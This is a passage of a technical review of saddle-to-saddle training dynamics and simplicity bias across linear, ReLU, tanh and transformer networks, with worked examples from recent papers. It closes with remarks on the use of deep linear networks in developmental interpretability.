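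The amount of data can change which feature a network prefers. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as a compressor that minimises the bits needed to describe its model plus the bits needed to correct the model's errors. The number of bits needed to describe a given model is fixed, while the number needed to correct its errors grows with the number of examples.

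Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and adds 0.3 bits of error per example, while a reliable feature takes 1,000 bits and adds 0.05 per example. A complicated rule that also uses clues specific to the training conditions takes 10,000 bits and adds no excess error. The compressor uses the shortcut up to 3,600 examples, then the reliable feature up to 180,000, and then the complicated rule, which may fail when conditions change. A preference for simplicity therefore harms generalisation below 3,600 examples, where it favours the shortcut over the reliable feature, but helps between 3,600 and 180,000, where it rules out the complicated rule. In experiments with coloured and watermarked digits, Marty and colleagues found that nonlinear networks changed features in the order this account predicts.

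## How much of this carries over to nonlinear networks and transformers?

The linear theory depends on a product matrix that determines what the network computes, and on a conservation law that keeps the layers balanced. A nonlinear network has no such matrix, and the conservation law fails for most nonlinearities. The staircase of saddles could still occur, because nearly all architectures have layers that sum the outputs of many interchangeable units.

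### Saddles that use only a few units

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, build a general framework on this feature. They write the sum that a layer computes as

Σ_i φ(x; u_i) v_i,

where u_i stands for the incoming weights of unit i and v_i for its outgoing weights. In a fully connected layer a unit is a neuron, and in a convolutional layer it is a kernel, a small filter that slides over the input. In an attention layer, the part of a transformer that lets each token in a sequence draw on the others, a unit is an attention head.

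Suppose a network with one unit has reached its best fit, which still leaves some error. We can replace the unit with two copies that have the same incoming weights, and divide its outgoing weights between them, say 30% and 70%. The wider network computes the same function, and each of its gradients is a multiple of a gradient in the narrow network, so all of them are zero. The best fit of a narrow network is therefore a critical point of every wider network with the same architecture, and under mild conditions it is a saddle.

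Fukumizu and Amari found this construction for fully connected networks in 2000, along with another that adds a silent unit. Zhang and colleagues extended both to convolution and attention. They also added two more, one for units whose output scales with their incoming weights, such as ReLU neurons, and one for linear units. In their simulations, the saddles that training visited contained silent units or came from the two new constructions, and none came from simple splitting.

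The same symmetry keeps a wide network simple while it moves. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A silent unit stays silent, ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional, and linear units keep any linear dependence between their weights. A layer of 100 units under 98 such constraints acts like a layer of 2. If a small disturbance at a saddle breaks exactly one constraint, gradient flow ends at a critical point with at most one more effective unit. In this framework, "simple" means that the architecture can express the function with few units:

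| Architecture | Unit | A simpler solution has |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | neuron | lower rank |
| ReLU | neuron | fewer kinks, where the slope changes |
| Convolutional | kernel | fewer kernels |
| Self-attention | head | fewer heads |

Simplicity is therefore relative to the architecture. A function that needs only one attention head may need many ReLU neurons.

### Plateaus from the data and plateaus from the initial weights

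The results on saddles and constraints hold at any depth. It is harder to determine whether gradient flow breaks the constraints one at a time. Zhang and colleagues analysed this only for two-layer networks, partly by heuristic arguments, and found two mechanisms.

In linear networks, the separation between stages comes from the data, because small weights grow exponentially and fastest along the strongest singular direction of the input-output correlation. If the weights start at size ε, then when the leading part reaches a size of about 1, the rest has a size of about ε^(1 − s_2/s_1), where s_1 and s_2 are the two largest singular values. For ε = 0.001, this is about 0.006 if the singular values are 4 and 1, but about 0.5 if they are 1 and 0.9, in which case the stages overlap.

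In linear self-attention, differences in the initial weights separate the stages. This form of attention omits the softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into averaging weights. Each head multiplies two sets of incoming weights, the keys and the queries, so φ is quadratic in them. The simplest example of this kind of growth is dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.009, the second is only at 0.08 when the first reaches 1. Under exponential growth, it would be at 0.9. One head therefore grows much sooner than the others, even if all directions in the data are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that plateaus caused by the data lead to low-rank weights, whereas plateaus caused by the initial weights lead to sparse ones.

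In simulations of tasks with three singular values, making the values equal left the linear network with only its first plateau, while linear self-attention still had several. Adding hidden units hardly changed the linear network's loss curve, but adding heads shortened the attention model's plateaus, because the largest random starting values lie closer together when there are more of them.

In another test, linear networks started from large weights that were almost low-rank. The loss fell exponentially at first, and the plateaus came later. If the starting rank was high enough for the task, the loss fell exponentially without any plateau, but the network still ended with low-rank weights. An exponential loss curve is therefore not enough to show that training is lazy.

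Zhang and colleagues also trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart. In both kinds of network, the loss dropped twice, and each drop coincided with the growth of one singular value of the first layer. The second plateau was longer for 3 and 5 than for 0 and 1, which are easier to distinguish. The singular value that governs this plateau in the linear network is 1.38 for the harder pair and 3.90 for the easier one.

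The argument only partly carries over to tanh networks. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so small weights first become rank-one, as they do in a linear network. But tanh neurons with proportional weights do not stay proportional, so nothing leads the network to a saddle with one effective unit. The loss still drops abruptly at first, but the theory cannot predict what follows. The theory also does not cover ordinary softmax attention. A softmax head with zero keys and queries averages over all tokens instead of outputting zero, which changes the dynamics near the origin.

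Zhang and colleagues also simulated deeper networks, and they conjecture that the same two mechanisms apply layer by layer. Their simulations suggest that depth matters less in networks with skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers. In a four-layer network with a skip connection around two layers, the weights in those two layers stayed near zero and the network learned much like a two-layer network. Transformers have skip connections, so the very long waits of deep linear networks may not occur in them.

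### Leaving the origin with smooth units

Rawal and DeWeese, whose law for the length of the first plateau appeared earlier, explain why that law survives in deep networks with smooth units such as tanh. In a linear network, the difference between the sums of squared weights in neighbouring layers is constant. With an activation function σ, it changes at a rate controlled by

zσ′(z) − σ(z),

where z is the input to a unit. This quantity is zero for linear and ReLU units. For tanh, its size is 0.7% of the unit's output at z = 0.1, 45% at z = 1 and 85% at z = 2. The conservation law is therefore accurate while the units operate near zero and fails once they saturate, as their response flattens out.

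For small initial weights, Rawal and DeWeese proved that the law stays accurate enough until the network leaves the origin. The duration of the plateau is then inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the average of y·x over the data. The parts of a target can cancel in this average. For a target built from two equally strong features with whitened inputs, widening the angle between their directions from 90 to 150 degrees reduces Γ by a factor of 2.7, so the plateau lasts 2.7 times as long. Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant to a single MNIST setting and then closely predicted the escape times in their other settings with MNIST and CIFAR-10 inputs. Their predictions were also close for class labels as targets, with a separately fitted constant.

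They also proved that all features of the target leave the origin together if the network has one output. With whitened inputs, perpendicular features and amplitudes of 4 and 1, the network's correlations with the two features grow in a fixed ratio of 4 to 1. This agrees with the linear theory, because a linear network with one output has only one mode and so lacks the staircase seen with several outputs. The proof requires Γ to be positive and covers training only up to the first escape, so it does not describe how the network later learns the nonlinear part of the target.

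### ReLU networks: low rank in the deeper layers

A ReLU unit has a kink at zero, so it is not approximately linear there, and these arguments do not apply. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) instead uses how the network's output scales with its weights. Doubling all the weights of a depth-N ReLU network without bias terms multiplies its output by 2^N. Near the origin, the path followed by the direction of the weight vector therefore does not depend on the vector's length. Once the vector settles into an escape direction, it grows along a straight line until the output is no longer small.

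Bantzis and colleagues proved that in the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the share of the sum of squared singular values that lies outside the leading one is at most

8z/(1 − z), with z = c/√ℓ,

where c depends on the data and on the escape speed. The constant doesn't grow with depth, because the fastest escape speed never falls as layers are added. If the speed is half the largest value that the size of the data would allow, c is about 2.4, and the bound falls below 100% only after layer 449. The theorem thus establishes a trend with depth but guarantees nothing for networks of ordinary depth.

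In a ReLU network, the early layers can have rank above one during the first escape, whereas every layer of a linear network has rank one. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points evenly on a circle and gave neighbouring points opposite labels. A single ReLU neuron responds to neighbouring points together, so their contributions partly cancel, and the best rank-one escape has speed 0.414. A depth-3 network can reach a speed of 0.5 by combining four first-layer neurons so that it responds only to two points on opposite sides of the circle, and its first weight matrix then has rank 2. In simulations, wider networks found this faster direction more often.

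A six-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST passed two saddles. After the first, one singular value dominated every layer, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second large one appeared toward the end of training. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that such networks search greedily through functions of increasing bottleneck rank, the smallest number of intermediate values through which a network can pass all the information its output needs. Any function with one output has a bottleneck rank of at most 1, so the measure can distinguish stages only in networks with several outputs.

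The later stages are hard to prove for two reasons. First, the layers are only approximately rank-one when they leave the origin. Second, gradient flow in a ReLU network generally conserves only the diagonal entries of W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ. The off-diagonal entries can change, whereas in a linear network their conservation helps keep the layers aligned.

### A complete path for one class of ReLU networks

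Zhang and colleagues noted in December 2025 that researchers had proved saddle-to-saddle dynamics for the full path from small initial weights only in diagonal linear networks. In May 2026, Town, Lewis and colleagues proved them for two-layer ReLU networks in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*. They assume that the inputs have length one and are perpendicular to each other, that the initial weights are balanced, and that no two neurons respond to the same set of relevant examples.

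Their description gives each neuron a score, similar to the scores in diagonal networks. Each neuron can fit the examples that activate it at the start and whose labels have the same sign as its outgoing weight. Its score starts at 0 and rises at a rate of (1/n)√(Σy²), where n is the total number of examples and the sum is over the labels y of the examples it can fit that are still unfitted. The first neuron to reach a score of 1 switches on and fits all its examples at once. The other neurons keep their scores, but those examples no longer contribute to their rates.

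In a dataset of four examples, all with label 1, neuron A responds to the first three and neuron B to the last two. A's score rises at a rate of 0.433 and B's at 0.354, so A switches on first, at time 2.31. Once A has fitted the first three examples, only the fourth is left, so B's rate drops to 0.25 and it switches on at time 3.04. The final sum of squared weights is about 5.5, whereas a single neuron that responded to all four examples could fit them with 4.

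So gradient flow need not reach the smallest sum of squares. Town and colleagues proved that, with high probability, it comes within a constant factor of that minimum when the labels are of similar size. If all labels are 1 or −1, the factor is at most 5. Reaching the exact minimum generally takes about 2ⁿ neurons, while fitting the data takes about log n.

In a simulation with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times the algorithm predicted. This result is a nonlinear counterpart of the linear staircase, but perpendicular inputs make the problem much easier. There can be no more examples than input dimensions, and the output for one example can change without affecting the others.

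### Rank and attention in transformers

*Transformers Learn Through Gradual Rank Increase* (2023), by Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, contains the best-known theorem about rank in transformers. It shows that, for vanishing initial weights, the difference between the trained and initial weights increases in rank in steps. The theorem uses this difference because the initial matrices usually have full rank. However, it assumes that the attention weight matrices are diagonal. The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of its nonzero entries, so the proof is about coefficients growing from near zero one after another, as in a diagonal linear network. The singular directions are also fixed, so the proof avoids the main difficulty of matrix factorisation, which is that these directions can turn during training.

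Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues also trained transformers with ordinary weight matrices, and the rank of the change in those matrices again rose gradually, so the effect plausibly doesn't depend on diagonal weights. But a gradual rise in rank doesn't show that the network passes near a saddle at each step, and the proof doesn't extend to these models.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, kept full weight matrices and softmax attention but reduced the model to one layer with one head. Their training sequences come from a simple random process. With probability λ, the next token repeats the current one, and otherwise it is a fresh draw from fixed frequencies in which one token is more common than the rest. Chen and colleagues analysed gradient flow near successive critical points and found a cycle of four stages:

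1. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix both become rank-one, in directions set by the token frequencies. The attention weights barely move, because their gradient is zero to leading order. The network then approaches a saddle where it predicts the overall frequencies, whatever the current token.
2. At this saddle, only the attention weights have an unstable direction. They grow exponentially, and attention focuses on the most common token.
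3. The growing attention changes the embeddings in turn. The common token and the others shift in opposite directions, which weakens the focus.
4. The network separates the rarer tokens from each other by using a new embedding direction. If those tokens are all equally frequent, no such direction grows to leading order. A small difference δ in their frequencies creates one that grows at a rate proportional to δ.

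With λ = 0.5, a token with a frequency of 1% follows itself 50.5% of the time, but at the saddle after stage 1 the network still gives this repeat a probability of 1%. The order of learning resembles that of linear networks, which also learn rare cases later. The third stage is less typical of linear networks, because it partly undoes a pattern that the second stage built.

Chen and colleagues observed all four stages in a simulation with token frequencies of 75%, 19%, 5% and 1%, and the cycle then repeated for the second token. When trained on WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and TinyStories (simple children's stories), the same small model also focused first on common tokens such as "the" and later lost that focus.

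The theorems describe the region near each critical point and the motion on the rank-one surface. In simulations, the network travels from the first critical point to the second, but the theorems don't prove this. It is also only a hypothesis that later cycles follow the same mechanism. The analysis leaves out multiple heads, multiple layers and layer normalisation.

### Where the linear account fails

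A nonlinear network can learn in stages and still not end at a low-rank solution. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) proved in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* that gradient flow on small ReLU networks can fail to minimise rank, even approximately, for almost every dataset of two examples. They also proved that sufficiently deep ReLU networks do favour low rank in several settings, for example when the weights have the smallest sum of squares that fits the data. However, gradient flow without weight decay may not reach these minimum-norm solutions, as the orthogonal case shows. The evidence for low rank is therefore stronger in deep ReLU networks with weight decay than in shallow ones without it.

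An earlier result rules out a simple description of the end point. Vardi and Shamir (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, showed that no explicit function of the weights predicts which solution gradient flow selects, even for a single ReLU neuron. A small example shows how this can happen. Let the neuron have weights (w_1, w_2, w_3) and start near zero with a positive response to all three of these examples:

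- input (1, 0, 0), target 1
- input (1, −1, 1), target 0
- input (0, k, 0), target 2k

For any positive k, the neuron fits the data if w_1 = 1, w_2 = 2 and w_3 ≤ 1. If k is 10, w_2 rises almost at once, which switches the neuron off for the second example, and training ends near (1, 2, 0). If k is 0.01, w_2 approaches 2 very slowly. The neuron stays active on the second example long enough for training to push w_3 down to about −0.5, and w_3 stays there after the neuron switches off for that example. Training ends near (1, 2, −0.5).

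The set of solutions is the same in both cases, so if a function has a unique minimum on that set, the minimum can match at most one of the two end points. A linear model that started at zero would reach the solution with the smallest sum of squares, whatever k is. The ReLU neuron's end point depends on which examples were active and for how long. The weight vectors at the two end points differ in length by only about 2.5%, which fits Vardi and Shamir's further result that an approximate description is possible for a single neuron. They proved a similar impossibility for networks with one hidden layer, with balance between the layers as the one general exception.

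### Deep linear networks in developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability is a branch of alignment research that tries to understand networks by tracking how their internal structure forms during training. Researchers in this field can use deep linear networks as a solved example of stage-wise learning and as a test for measuring tools. One of these tools, the local learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume of weights whose loss is within a small tolerance of the minimum shrinks as that tolerance is reduced. For the two-weight network with ab = 1, the volume shrinks like the square root of the tolerance, so the coefficient is ½. If each weight had its own target, the coefficient would be 1. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) checked estimates for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights against the known exact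 values. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divided the training of two small transformers into periods according to changes in the estimated coefficient. These changes coincided with changes in the models' internal structure and behaviour.

The analogy is a good reason to look for stages in a transformer's training and to test methods on linear networks, where the right answer is known. But a stage in a transformer need not be a new mode or a visit to a saddle, since tanh networks can show a sudden drop in loss without the mechanism behind the linear staircase. A smooth loss curve can also hide stages, as it does in a linear network with very many modes. The linear theory gives no reason to expect a dangerous capability to appear in its own stage, or early enough for anyone to notice it before training ends.
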